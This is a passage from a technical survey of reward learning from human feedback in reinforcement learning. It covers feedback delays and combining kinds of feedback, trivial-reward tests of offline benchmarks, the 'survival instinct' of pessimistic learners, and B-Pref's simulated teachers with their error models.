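Yuan and colleagues used this arrangement to teach a simulated walker to do repeated front flips, a task for which a reward function is difficult to write. The agent first explored for 20,000 steps without feedback. The sampler then added 20 random pairs to the waiting list every 10,000 steps, and the reward model retrained after every 50 answers. The experiment used 200 answers in all, so the reward model retrained only four times. Even if annotators answer immediately, collecting 50 answers takes three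 batches, and by then the first batch is 20,000 steps old. Slower annotators lengthen this delay. The agent may have changed a good deal in that time, a problem that schedule sampling tries to reduce.

Some experiments need people to respond within a fraction of a second. In one of SHARPIE's intended uses, a person watches an agent in a maze and rewards it as it moves. If the agent takes 20 steps a second and the signal arrives half a second late, the reward is applied ten steps after the one the person meant. Delays cause the same problem when a person and an agent share control of a car. A waiting list doesn't solve this problem, so the experimenter has to slow the environment down or correct for the delay.

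Recorded data removes the delay, and every participant can see the same clips. RLHF-Blender favours it for these experiments because live training may need careful synchronisation and tuning. It also offers a compromise called progressive sampling, which shows recorded episodes in order of increasing skill. The teacher sees an agent that seems to improve, which helps researchers study how feedback changes during training. But the agent in the recordings did not learn from this teacher, so the teacher's mistakes have no effect on the later clips.

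Recorded data also limits the kinds of feedback people can give. People can rate or compare stored videos, but to correct a robot's mistake they need a simulator that can return to the moment before it, and to give a demonstration they need controls they can operate. A dataset that stores only observations and actions may not contain enough information to restart the simulator at the right moment.

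### A common model: reward-rational choice

If an experiment collects several kinds of feedback, the reward model needs some way to combine them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose interpreting each kind as a choice that the person makes, often without meaning to, from a set of options. Better options are more likely choices:

$$P(c^*\mid r,\mathcal C)=\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}.$$

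Here $\mathcal C$ is the set of options and $c^*$ is the one the person chose. The grounding function $\psi$ maps each option to agent behaviour $\xi$, and $r(\xi)$ is the reward of that behaviour. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses the better option.

In a comparison, the options are the two segments, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model with the rewards multiplied by $\beta$. For segments with rewards of 5 and 4, the chance of choosing the better one is 0.73 when $\beta=1$, as in the first section. It rises to 0.95 when $\beta=3$ and falls to 0.5 when $\beta=0$.

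A person giving a demonstration chooses from all the behaviour they could have shown, so one demonstration is evidence that the chosen behaviour is better than a huge number of alternatives, while a comparison gives evidence about only one. The same approach covers actions not intended as feedback. A person who switches a robot off has chosen a stationary robot over whatever it was about to do, which suggests that its next actions would have earned less reward than doing nothing.

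One reward model can learn from all these choices together, by maximising the product of their probabilities. The value of $\beta$ for each kind of feedback determines how much that feedback influences the model. If the experimenter sets $\beta$ too high for demonstrations, the model will be fitted to a clumsy demonstrator's errors as if they were deliberate choices. In the RLHF-Blender paper, Metz and colleagues discuss estimating $\beta$ from people's answers on a task with a known reward. They doubt that a single calibration is enough, since $\beta$ may vary with the task, the person and the stage of training.

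Ratings are harder to fit into the model. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) define the options and the grounding function for six kinds of feedback. For a rating, the options are the same segment paired with each possible score, and the grounding function discards the score. All ten scores therefore have the same reward, and the formula gives each a probability of one tenth however good the segment is. Taken literally, a rating would contain no information about the reward. A different grounding function might solve this, but in their experiments they train the reward model to predict the scores directly instead of using the choice formula.

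### An experiment with six kinds of feedback

Metz and colleagues then compared the six kinds in ten simulated environments: six with a moving robot, one with a robot arm and three with driving tasks. Programs with access to the true reward, or to expert agents trained on it, produced all the feedback. The clips came from agents at different stages of training.

| Kind | How the program produces it | What the reward model learns |
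|---|---|---|
| Rating | sorts segments into ten bands by return and scores them from 1 to 10 | to predict the score |
| Comparison | prefers the segment with the higher return and leaves out near-ties | to predict the choice |
| Demonstration | runs several experts from a saved state and keeps the best run | to rank it above random behaviour |
| Correction | pairs a segment with a better expert run from the same starting state | to rank the expert's run higher |
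| Description | groups similar states and actions and reports each group's average reward | to predict that reward |
| Descriptive preference | picks the group with the higher average reward from two | to predict the choice |

Each kind of feedback had 10,000 items, and segments lasted up to 50 steps. Metz and colleagues first trained the reward model on these items, then kept it fixed while a new agent learned from it. They repeated this with five feedback datasets and five seeds.

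Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best for the swimming robot. Comparisons, the usual choice in RLHF, were often no better than the alternatives. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. For the swimming robot and the ant, the agents were much worse than ones trained on the true reward.

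Metz and colleagues also combined the kinds of feedback by averaging the outputs of the six reward models, but this did not always help. For a running robot called HalfCheetah, the combination did as well as the best single kind. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. In an earlier trial on HalfCheetah, every pair of kinds that left out corrections did better than either kind alone, while including corrections tended to worsen the combination.

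Metz and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the assumption that comparisons are superior. This is reasonable for their simulation, but it is not yet a basis for deciding what to ask a person, because 10,000 descriptions contain far more information than 10,000 comparisons. The answer to a comparison without ties has an entropy of at most 0.69 nats, and a score out of ten has at most 2.30 nats, while a description gives the average true reward as an exact number. The dataset contains about 500,000 steps, so each of the 10,000 groups covers about 50 of them on average. Together, the descriptions are nearly a table of the reward function for the whole dataset, and it would be surprising if a reward model learned badly from that.

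A person would find such descriptions very hard to give. They would have to assign an exact value to the average of 50 robot postures, which may be a posture the robot never took. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult.

They also tried smaller amounts of feedback, with three seeds for each amount. Comparisons did relatively well with few items, while ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. This suggests that the best kind of feedback depends on how much is available, but the test put descriptions at some disadvantage because the program made 10,000 narrow groups and then discarded most of them. With little feedback, fewer, broader groups that still cover all the behaviour would make more sense.

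### What would be a fair budget?

Giving each kind of feedback the same number of queries is simple and easy to reproduce, but what counts as one query is arbitrary. A 50-step demonstration could count as one query or as 50. In Uni-RLHF's attribute task, an annotator compares two clips of a walking robot on five qualities, so 100 pairs produce 500 labels. Equal query counts make sense for comparing methods that use the same kind of feedback, but across different kinds they favour whichever gives the most information per query.

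Comparing kinds of feedback at equal teacher time is closer to how a real project pays for them. At 900 comparisons an hour, roughly the pace of the backflip experiment, one person would need about 11 hours to give 10,000 comparisons. If we assume a demonstration takes two minutes, the same person could give about 330 in that time. Metz and colleagues' simulation supplied 10,000 demonstrations, and its result for them could be quite different with 330.

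Teacher time depends on the interface as well as the kind of feedback. For visual feedback in Atari games, for example, Uni-RLHF outlines every object automatically, and the annotator only removes the irrelevant ones. With a worse interface, the same kind of feedback would take much longer. The experimenter also has to decide whether to count the time teachers spend on training and failed attempts. That could matter a great deal for demonstrations, which take skill, and very little for comparisons.

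Equal information would mean asking enough queries of each kind to reduce uncertainty about the reward by the same amount. The experimenter can't set these numbers in advance, because how much an answer adds depends on what the reward model has already learned and how reliable the teacher is. Equalizing information also removes a difference that the experiment should measure. If people can convey more about a task in an hour of corrections than in an hour of comparisons, that is a good reason to ask for corrections. Equal information is more useful for checking a learning algorithm, because a method that does worse than others with the same amount of information is probably failing to use some of it.

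Teacher time therefore seems the best of the three for deciding what to ask people, even though simulated teachers take none. An experimenter could first have a small group of people give each kind of feedback on the same screen, and measure how long they take and how often they are wrong. RLHF-Blender's timestamps would be enough to estimate the time. The simulated teachers could then answer at those speeds and error rates, with budgets of one, five and twenty hours, to show whether the best kind of feedback changes as the budget grows.

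## Which environments can tell a good learned reward from a bad one?

Comparing kinds of feedback, query rules or budgets is useful only if a more accurate reward model produces a better agent. This is not the case on many standard offline datasets, where an agent can score well even when trained on a reward that contains no information about the task. On these datasets, a method that learned nothing from its teacher may look as good as one that recovered the true reward exactly.

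### The trivial-reward test

Shin and colleagues tested 17 offline tasks for this problem. On each dataset they trained a policy with the true rewards, then trained again with every reward replaced by the dataset's average, and again with every reward replaced by zero. The policy learner was advantage-weighted regression, and each score is an average over three seeds. Write $G$ for the score with the true reward, $A$ for the score with the average reward, $Z$ for the score with zeros and $U$ for the score of a policy that acts at random. The degradation is

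$$\frac{\max\left(G-\max(A,Z,U),\,0\right)}{G-\min(A,Z,U)}\times 100\%.$$

On Maze2D-Medium, the random policy scores highest of the three uninformative alternatives, at 44.8, and the average reward scores lowest, at 30.5. The true reward scores 134.6, so the degradation is $(134.6-44.8)/(134.6-30.5)=89.8/104.1$, or 86.3%. On Hopper-Medium, a dataset of recordings of a one-legged hopping robot, the average reward scores higher than the true reward, so the numerator and the degradation are both zero.

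The last part of a locomotion dataset's name describes where the recordings come from: a random policy, a partly trained agent ("medium"), a fully trained one ("expert") or a mixture. A "medium-replay" dataset contains everything an agent did in training until it reached the medium level.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zeros | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
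| Flow-Merge | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| HalfCheetah-Random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah-Medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah-Expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 | 0% |
| Hopper-Random | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 18.3 | 0% |
| Hopper-Medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |

Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20%, to leave room for a learned reward to improve on an uninformative one. Five tasks passed: both Maze2D tasks, Flow-Merge, Kitchen-Complete (25.0%) and HalfCheetah-Random. HalfCheetah-Random is borderline, since the printed scores give 19.98%. None of the five Hopper datasets exceeded 1.2%.

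The published figures for the three kitchen tasks are 25.0%, 16.7% and 0%, but the formula gives 0% for all three when applied to the printed scores. Those scores have only one decimal, so rounding could explain the 25.0%, because 0.34 and 0.255 would both print as 0.3 and would give 25%. Rounding cannot explain the 16.7% for Kitchen-Mixed, where the average reward scored 0.5 and the true reward 0.3. Kitchen-Complete's place among the five is therefore less certain than that of the mazes.

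A degradation of zero can also mean that the policy learner is too weak to use any reward. On HalfCheetah-Expert, the agent scored 467.8 with the true reward, far below the 4,096 it reached on the medium recordings, so it was not copying the expert well. Shin and colleagues write that a trivial reward often leads to expert performance on expert data, but their results for this dataset show only that it did no worse than the true reward.

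### Why a meaningless reward can work

With advantage-weighted regression, the reason is easy to see from the algorithm. It trains the policy to repeat each recorded action with a weight of

$$w=\exp\left(\frac{R-V(s)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $R$ is the return that followed the action in the data, $V(s)$ is the average return from that state, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the weight depends on the outcome. If every reward is zero, $R$ and $V(s)$ are zero too, and every action gets a weight of 1. The algorithm then becomes behavioural cloning, so it does about as well as the behaviour in the recordings.

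A constant reward has the same effect if all the recorded runs are equally long. If some runs end early, the constant favours the longer ones. Suppose every step earns 0.1 and two recorded runs continue from the same state, one for 10 more steps and the other for 20. Without discounting, their returns are 1 and 2, averaging 1.5. With $\lambda=1$, the weights are 0.61 and 1.65, so the learner copies the longer run 2.7 times as strongly. In a task where a run ends when the robot falls over, this teaches the agent to stay upright.

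That probably explains the result for Hopper-Random. With all rewards set to zero, the agent scored 29.1, not much better than the random policy. With every reward set to the average, which contains no more information about how to hop, it scored 129.8. The average is positive because Hopper's reward includes a bonus for every step the robot stays upright, so the agent copied the runs that took longest to fall.

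### The survival instinct

Some agents trained on a wrong reward do much better than the behaviour in their data, which imitation cannot explain. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose that pessimism is the cause. Most offline algorithms cannot try out new actions, so they assume a low value for actions that are rare or missing in the data. To avoid those low values, the agent must choose actions that keep it in familiar situations for the rest of the episode, which takes more planning than copying one recorded action at a time.

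Their simplest example is a grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. Recorded runs ended at once if they touched the lava and otherwise continued until a time limit. An agent that reached the key could stay there forever. A pessimistic learner found the key even when the rewards were all zero, random, or the true rewards with the sign reversed, while behavioural cloning failed on the same data. The pessimistic learner succeeded because it treated shorter runs as having the lowest return, and the longest runs in the data were the ones that reached the key.

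Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem,

$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^{\pi}_{c}\le 0.$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}$ is the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ under the reward in the data, $\tilde r$, which may be wrong. The function $c$ is 1 for state-action pairs that are not in the data and 0 for the rest, so the constraint allows only policies that stay within the data. If all of those policies are good, the chosen policy will be good whatever $\tilde r$ is.

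Whether all policies that stay within the data are good depends on how the experimenters collected the data. Li and colleagues call the data positively biased when they are. Expert recordings have this bias because a policy can stay within them only by following the expert. Recordings of poor agents can have it too, if longer runs are also better, as when every fall ends a run. The theory also assumes that the data cover the states and actions of an optimal policy.

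To test this, Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five offline learners, mostly on 15 locomotion datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks. The table gives some of their results for ATAC, which they can prove is pessimistic, and for conservative Q-learning (CQL). A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Each figure is an average over ten seeds.

| Dataset | Learner | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zeros | Random reward | Negated reward |
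|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Random | ATAC | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper-Medium | ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper-Medium-Replay | ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d-Medium | CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| HalfCheetah-Medium | CQL | 57.2 | – | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 |
| HalfCheetah-Random | CQL | 30.7 | – | 1.0 | −1.4 | −5.4 |

On Hopper-Medium, agents trained on each of the three wrong rewards scored above 90, while the recorded behaviour scores 44.3 and behavioural cloning 53.3. The agents also stayed upright for almost the full 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the recordings. Imitation alone could not have produced either result.

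Wrong rewards did worse on Hopper-Medium-Replay, which contains behaviour from many stages of training and so includes many ways to stay upright without hopping well. A hopper that stands still for 1,000 steps scores about 31 on this scale from the survival bonus alone. PSPI, another of the pessimistic learners, scored 31.0 with the negated reward and never fell, so it had probably learned to stand still. The negated reward penalises forward movement, and standing still was the slowest behaviour that stayed within the data.

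HalfCheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, so its recordings have no length bias. On every dataset except the expert one, agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour.

Some of the differences in the table do not come from the reward. In the wrong-reward runs for Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues also removed the steps in which the robot fell. The fourth column shows the effect of removing those steps while keeping the correct reward. ATAC's score on Hopper-Random rose from 5.6 to 18.8, which accounts for much of the apparent advantage of the wrong rewards there. CQL's score on Walker2d-Medium fell from 81.4 to 2.1, so its low scores with wrong rewards on that dataset are not evidence that it needs a good reward.

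Li and colleagues also tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, usually by trying up to four settings and keeping the one with the best true score. Someone who had only the wrong reward could not choose settings this way and would probably get worse results.

Whether a dataset passes the trivial-reward test can depend on the policy learner. With advantage-weighted regression, HalfCheetah-Medium gets 2.5% and fails. With the CQL scores in the table and 0 for the random policy, the same formula gives $(57.2-43.2)/57.2$, or 24%, which would pass. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues did not test the average reward. Still, it suggests that a list of suitable datasets is reliable only for the learner used to make it, and that experimenters should repeat the test with their own learner.

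Li and colleagues suggest a measure of their own, the estimated positive bias:

$$\frac{J^*}{\max\left(J^*-J_{\text{wrong}},\,0\right)},$$

where $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible score and $J_{\text{wrong}}$ is the lowest of the scores with zero, random and negated rewards. If we take $J^*$ to be 100, ATAC's results give about 12 for Hopper-Medium and 1.9 for Hopper-Medium-Replay. A testbed for reward learning needs datasets with low values. This measure is less likely than Shin and colleagues' to reject a dataset, because it uses the worst of the wrong rewards where theirs uses the best.

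### What this means for published comparisons

Uni-RLHF's main results include locomotion datasets from the Hopper and HalfCheetah families, most of which failed the trivial-reward test. Papers from as late as 2026 report results on such datasets. These scores are weak evidence of how well a method learned the reward, even if they are accurate.

With a learner like ATAC, an agent trained on crowd labels would probably match one trained on the true reward on Hopper-Medium even if the labels were random. A higher score can be just as hard to interpret as a matching one. On Hopper-Random with the falls removed, ATAC scored higher with the negated reward, the worst possible reward model, than with the true reward (30.5 versus 18.8).

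Averaging over a suite makes this harder to notice. If two methods differ by 20 points on each of three mazes and score the same on nine locomotion datasets where results hardly depend on the reward, the average difference is only 5 points. A reader could easily conclude that the methods are nearly equally good.

Reporting the same learner's score with every reward set to zero would help a great deal, and it requires no feedback. For example, CQL on HalfCheetah-Medium scores 43.2 with zero rewards and 57.2 with the true reward. A method that scored 50 would reach 87% of the true-reward score, but its learned reward would account for 6.8 of the 14 points available, or 49%.

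### Data that make the reward matter

Shin and colleagues found that the reward mattered most where the recordings were varied or came from many tasks. In Maze2D, for example, the data are one long recording of a ball travelling to randomly chosen places, so an agent that imitates it wanders around the maze. But varied data aren't always enough. Hopper-Random is a poor test because early falls reveal part of the task, and Flow-Ring, a traffic task with random data, had a degradation of only 0.3%.

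Shin and colleagues also designed open-ended tasks, in which an agent can learn different goals from the same recordings. In an open maze, the agent learned to circle anticlockwise, to trace a Z or the digit 2, or to stay near the top, depending on the preferences it was given. No recording contained a complete anticlockwise circuit, so the agent had to join parts of different runs. In another maze, it learned from 25 queries to take a longer route around a region that the teacher wanted it to avoid.

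The evidence for the maze tasks is mostly pictures of the agent's paths, but the results for CartPole, a cart with a pole hinged to it, include numbers. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random runs of 200 steps each and changed the simulator so that a run continued after the pole fell. They then trained one agent to balance the pole and two to spin it in opposite directions.

| Goal | Average steps out of 200 in the recordings | Average steps out of 200 after training |
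|---|---|---|
| Balance the pole | 23.1 | 111.4 |
| Spin it clockwise | 71.4 | 128.2 |
| Spin it anticlockwise | 72.1 | 190.4 |

They did not train an agent on zeros for comparison, but the two spinning tasks provide a control. A pole can't turn both ways at once, so the clockwise and anticlockwise steps of any single policy add up to at most 200. A learner that ignored the preferences would produce the same policy for both tasks, so its total could not exceed 200. The two trained agents together reached 318.6, so the preferences must have made a difference.

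In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built a larger collection because agents could do well on the usual locomotion datasets even with wrong rewards. The collection uses Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), which includes walking and hopping robots.

For the medium-replay datasets, Choi and colleagues trained agents online with the true reward and three seeds, and kept everything the agents did. They aimed to stop when about half the attempts succeeded, but they checked only every 50,000 steps, so the final success rates range from 32% to 78%. For three further robot-arm datasets, they mixed 100 expert runs of the task, 100 expert runs of a different task, 200 random runs, and 200 runs in which each action was equally likely to be expert or random. Half of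 the expert runs of the task used different object and goal positions, and noise was added to the actions. An agent that only stayed within such a mixture would often do the wrong task or nothing useful.

They then trained implicit Q-learning, an offline learner, with the true reward and with the three wrong rewards that Li and colleagues used. The table shows success rates in per cent on five of the eight robot-arm tasks with medium-replay data.

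| Task | True reward | Zeros | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-close | 93.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lever-pull | 98.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Drawer-open | 100.0 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 |
| Dial-turn | 75.4 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 2.4 |
| Sweep-into | 78.8 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 0.1 |

Sweep-into has the smallest relative drop of the eight tasks, and even there the score with zero rewards is less than a third of the score with the true reward. All eight tasks would easily pass a 20% threshold if the average reward did no better than zero rewards.

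Li and colleagues had found the opposite on some Meta-World tasks. In their drawer-closing task, CQL succeeded 91% of the time with the true reward and at least 96% of the time with each wrong one. They had changed the environment so that success ended the episode, which distinguishes successful runs from failed ones. In the original version, every run lasts 500 steps, and Li and colleagues note that its data generally have no positive bias. Researchers who use Meta-World as a testbed should therefore state how episodes end, because the task name alone doesn't show whether the data are suitable.

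A task can pass the test with zeros and still fail to separate a rough reward model from an accurate one. Choi and colleagues compared the usual reward model with their own method, which asks the teacher to place segments in ranked lists and also changes the preference formula. With 500 answers, the success rates on box-close were 10.3% for the usual model and 51.5% for theirs, while on drawer-open they were 98.1% and 99.4%. Drawer-open needs some information about the reward, but both methods supplied enough.

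A stricter test would make the reward worse in stages and check whether the agent's score falls at each stage. Choi and colleagues did something similar when they reversed up to 30% of the simulated teacher's answers, but they wanted to compare methods rather than choose tasks.

Later preference-learning work, including papers from 2025, has reused these datasets, which makes results easier to compare. However, the medium-replay recordings come from agents trained on the tasks' own rewards, so they may contain few examples of behaviour that people would prefer but those rewards do not encourage. This makes them less suitable than Shin and colleagues' open-ended tasks for testing whether a method can learn a new goal.

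### Episode endings in online learning

An online agent can try actions that nobody has recorded, so limited data do not restrict it in the same way. Episode endings can still tell it part of the goal. Hopper's reward at each step is

$$r=\mathbb 1[\text{upright}]+\frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t}-0.001\lVert\tau\rVert^2,$$

which gives 1 for staying upright, adds the forward speed and subtracts a small penalty for the torques $\tau$. If a fall ends the episode, a reward model that outputs 1 for everything has the same effect as the survival bonus. This is another case of the termination bias that Freire and colleagues found in GAIL.

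Preference learning is especially vulnerable because comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine the constant part of the reward. Suppose one policy earns 2 per step for 10 steps before its episode ends, and another earns 1 per step for 30 steps. Their returns are 20 and 30, so the second is better. A reward model whose output is 1.5 lower at every step predicts the same answer to every query, but the returns become 5 and −15, so the first policy scores higher.

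Fixed-length episodes solve this problem. If every episode lasts $T$ steps, adding a constant $k$ to the reward adds $kT$ to every policy's return, or another fixed amount with discounting, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The software suite seals provides fixed-length versions of standard robot tasks, along with the diagnostic tasks of Freire and colleagues. In these versions, a hopper that falls over stays in the simulation until time runs out, so the agent has to learn from the feedback that falling is bad. DMControl's locomotion tasks also run for a fixed time.

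The change has drawbacks. Early in training, the simulator spends much of its time on robots lying on the floor, and the teacher may have to judge clips of them. Scores are no longer comparable with published results for the original task. In tasks with a goal, the designer also has to decide what happens after the agent reaches it. For example, the agent could stay there and keep earning the same reward.

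There is also a case for keeping early endings, since a real robot that falls over usually has to stop, and a practical system should be able to learn from that. An experimenter who keeps them can train one agent on a constant reward of +1 and another on −1, and report both scores next to the method's. If either score is close to the method's, most of the method's score could have come from the way episodes end.

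An offline learner can succeed by imitation even when episodes have a fixed length. Every recording in HalfCheetah-Expert lasts 1,000 steps, and all five learners that Li and colleagues tested still reached expert level on it with wrong rewards. An offline testbed therefore needs varied recordings as well as fixed-length episodes.

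## How are human teachers simulated, and what do the simulations miss?

Testbeds simulate teachers because experiments need more answers than people can reasonably give. Testing one method with six kinds of teacher on one walking task, with ten runs per teacher and 2,000 queries per run, takes 120,000 answers, or 133 hours of work for one person at 900 comparisons an hour. A program that reads the ground-truth reward can give these answers while the agent trains, with almost no extra computation. It also gives the same answers when another laboratory repeats the experiment with the same seeds, whereas people get tired and change their minds. Because the experimenter knows the right answer to every query, they can also add mistakes at a chosen rate and measure how much these reduce performance.

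Earlier experiments mostly used a simulated teacher that never made a mistake. Lee and colleagues considered this unrealistic, so for *B-Pref* they built SimTeacher, a program that imitates several ways people's answers go wrong.

### The SimTeacher algorithm

SimTeacher takes two segments, adds up the ground-truth reward over each, and then works through four steps:

1. If both segments earn less than a skip threshold, $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it discards the query. This stands for a person who sees nothing worth preferring in either clip.
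2. If the two returns differ by less than an equality threshold, $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it records a tie.
3. Otherwise it draws a choice at random, with the probability given below.
4. With probability $\epsilon$, it records the opposite of that choice, like a person who presses the wrong key.

The probability in the third step is

$$P[\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1]=\frac{\exp\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r(s^0_t,a^0_t)\right)}{\sum_{i\in\{0,1\}}\exp\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r(s^i_t,a^i_t)\right)}.$$

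The rationality constant $\beta$ works as in the reward-rational choice model. The discount $\gamma$ makes the teacher short-sighted by giving full weight to the last step of the segment and progressively less to earlier steps. With $\gamma=0.9$ and segments of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, so the teacher's answer depends mostly on how the segment ends.

Lee and colleagues built six teachers from these settings. The Oracle has unlimited rationality, no discounting, no errors and both thresholds at zero. Each of the other five differs from the Oracle in one setting.

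| Teacher | Change from the Oracle | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | always prefers the higher return |
| Stoc | $\beta=1$ | often picks the worse segment when the returns are close |
| Mistake | $\epsilon=0.1$ | reverses 10% of answers, however obvious |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}}>0$ | discards pairs in which both segments earn little |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}}>0$ | declares a tie when the returns are close |
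| Myopic | $\gamma=0.9$ | gives most weight to the end of the clip |

Anyone who reuses the algorithm with the error rate of 0 printed in the appendix would get a Mistake teacher identical to the Oracle, so the 0.1 in the main text must be the intended value. A skip threshold of zero turns skipping off only if returns are never negative. In a task that gives the agent a negative reward at every step, the Oracle would discard every query.

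An experimenter can also combine the settings. Take two segments with returns of 5 and 4, a rationality constant of 1 and an error rate of 10%. The third step picks the better segment with probability 0.731, and the fourth reverses a tenth of the choices. The teacher therefore prefers the better segment with probability

$$0.9\times0.731+0.1\times0.269=0.685,$$

or about 68% of the time.

Multiplying every reward in the environment by ten leaves the task and the ranking of policies unchanged, but the two segments' returns become 50 and 40. The third step now picks the better segment more than 99.99% of the time, and the teacher as a whole is right 90% of the time. The rationality constant, though unchanged, now causes almost none of the teacher's errors instead of most of them.

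Reward scales vary between environments. Suppose segments typically earn a total reward of about 40 in one environment and 200 in another. If two segments differ by 10%, their rewards are 4 apart in the first environment and 20 apart in the second. A simulated teacher with $\beta=1$ would choose the worse segment 1.8% of the time in the first and almost never in the second.

Lee and colleagues saw this problem for the two thresholds and made them depend on the agent's current performance:

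$$\delta=0.1\times\frac{H}{T}\,R_{\text{avg}},$$

where $H$ is the length of a segment, $T$ the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ the agent's average return. If the agent earns 600 in an episode of 1,000 steps, a 50-step segment earns 30 on average and the threshold is 3. Earlier in training, when the agent earned only 100, the threshold was 0.5.

However, they kept the rationality constant $\beta$ at 1 in every environment. If the Stoc teacher does more harm in one environment than in another, the method may be less robust there, or the rewards may be smaller. An experimenter can avoid this ambiguity by choosing $\beta$ separately for each environment, so that the teacher picks the better segment on, say, 80% of a fixed set of pairs. The experimenter could then report that percentage along with $\beta$.

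### What the six teachers showed

Lee and colleagues compared two methods on their four tasks, with ten runs each. PrefPPO is Christiano and colleagues' method with PPO as the policy learner, which learns only from the agent's recent behaviour. PEBBLE uses SAC, which also learns from stored experience, and recalculates the rewards for all of that experience whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE normally begins with an exploration period, in which the agent earns a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. To make the comparison fairer, Lee and colleagues also gave PrefPPO this exploration period and used the same rule for selecting queries in both methods.

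PEBBLE did better in most of the environments, and by a large margin on the robot-arm tasks. Both methods used the same exploration period and query rule, so PEBBLE's advantage probably comes from reusing old experience. The advantage is therefore weak evidence that PEBBLE learns better from a teacher.

Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, whose answers are never wrong, and often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. The loss function helps explain why a 10% error rate is so harmful. If the reward model gives the better segment a 99% chance of being preferred, a correct answer barely changes the model, while a wrong answer produces a gradient on the predicted reward gap that is 99 times as large and in the opposite direction. With only a few hundred or a few thousand answers, there may not be enough correct ones about similar segments to undo this.

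A common remedy is to soften the labels by training the reward model towards 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. Lee and colleagues tried this on the Walker task with the Mistake teacher, using 500 queries and five runs, and it hardly helped. This may be partly because the softened labels suit a teacher who is wrong 5% of the time, while the Mistake teacher is wrong 10% of the time.

On Quadruped, the harder of the two walking tasks, agents did better with the Equal and Skip teachers than with the Oracle. A plausible explanation is that the Oracle has to choose even between returns of 30.0 and 29.9, and it gives the same answer as it would for 30 and 0. A tie gives the reward model the extra information that the gap is small. The score with a perfect teacher therefore may not be an upper limit.

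Researchers still use B-Pref's errors. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapted them to a teacher that labels single segments good or bad. The program picks one of the five error types at random for each label, and the experiments' two noise levels changed 16% and 28% of the labels.

Unlike SimTeacher, their simulation includes users who want different things. For a hopping robot, each scripted user has their own weights for energy efficiency, posture and regularity of gait, and calls a segment good if the weighted score exceeds 0.5. Suppose a segment scores 0.9 for efficiency and 0.3 for each of the others. A user who weights efficiency at 0.8 and the others at 0.1 each scores the segment 0.78 and calls it good. A user who weights posture at 0.8 and the others at 0.1 each scores it 0.36 and calls it bad. Both answers are correct given each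 user's preferences, but a method that assumes a single teacher would have to treat one of them as a mistake.

### Errors that depend on what the teacher sees

The Mistake teacher is as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a difficult one. People presumably make more mistakes when two clips look alike or when the important detail is hard to see. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this matters by reversing 10, 20, 30 or 40% of a perfect teacher's answers and varying which ones were reversed.

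| Noise | Answers the program reverses |
|---|---|
| Uniform | any, at random |
| Distance | those on pairs with similar states and actions |
| VAE | the same, but a neural network first compresses each segment and the program compares the results |
| Magnitude | those on pairs that differ in the size of some feature, such as torque |
| Margin | those on pairs for which the reward model currently predicts nearly equal returns |
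| Hybrid (three versions) | those that score highest on a mixture of margin and one of distance, VAE or magnitude |

B-Pref's Stoc teacher already has one such pattern, since it errs mostly on pairs with similar true returns. The newer patterns depend on how the behaviour looks or on what the reward model has learned so far.

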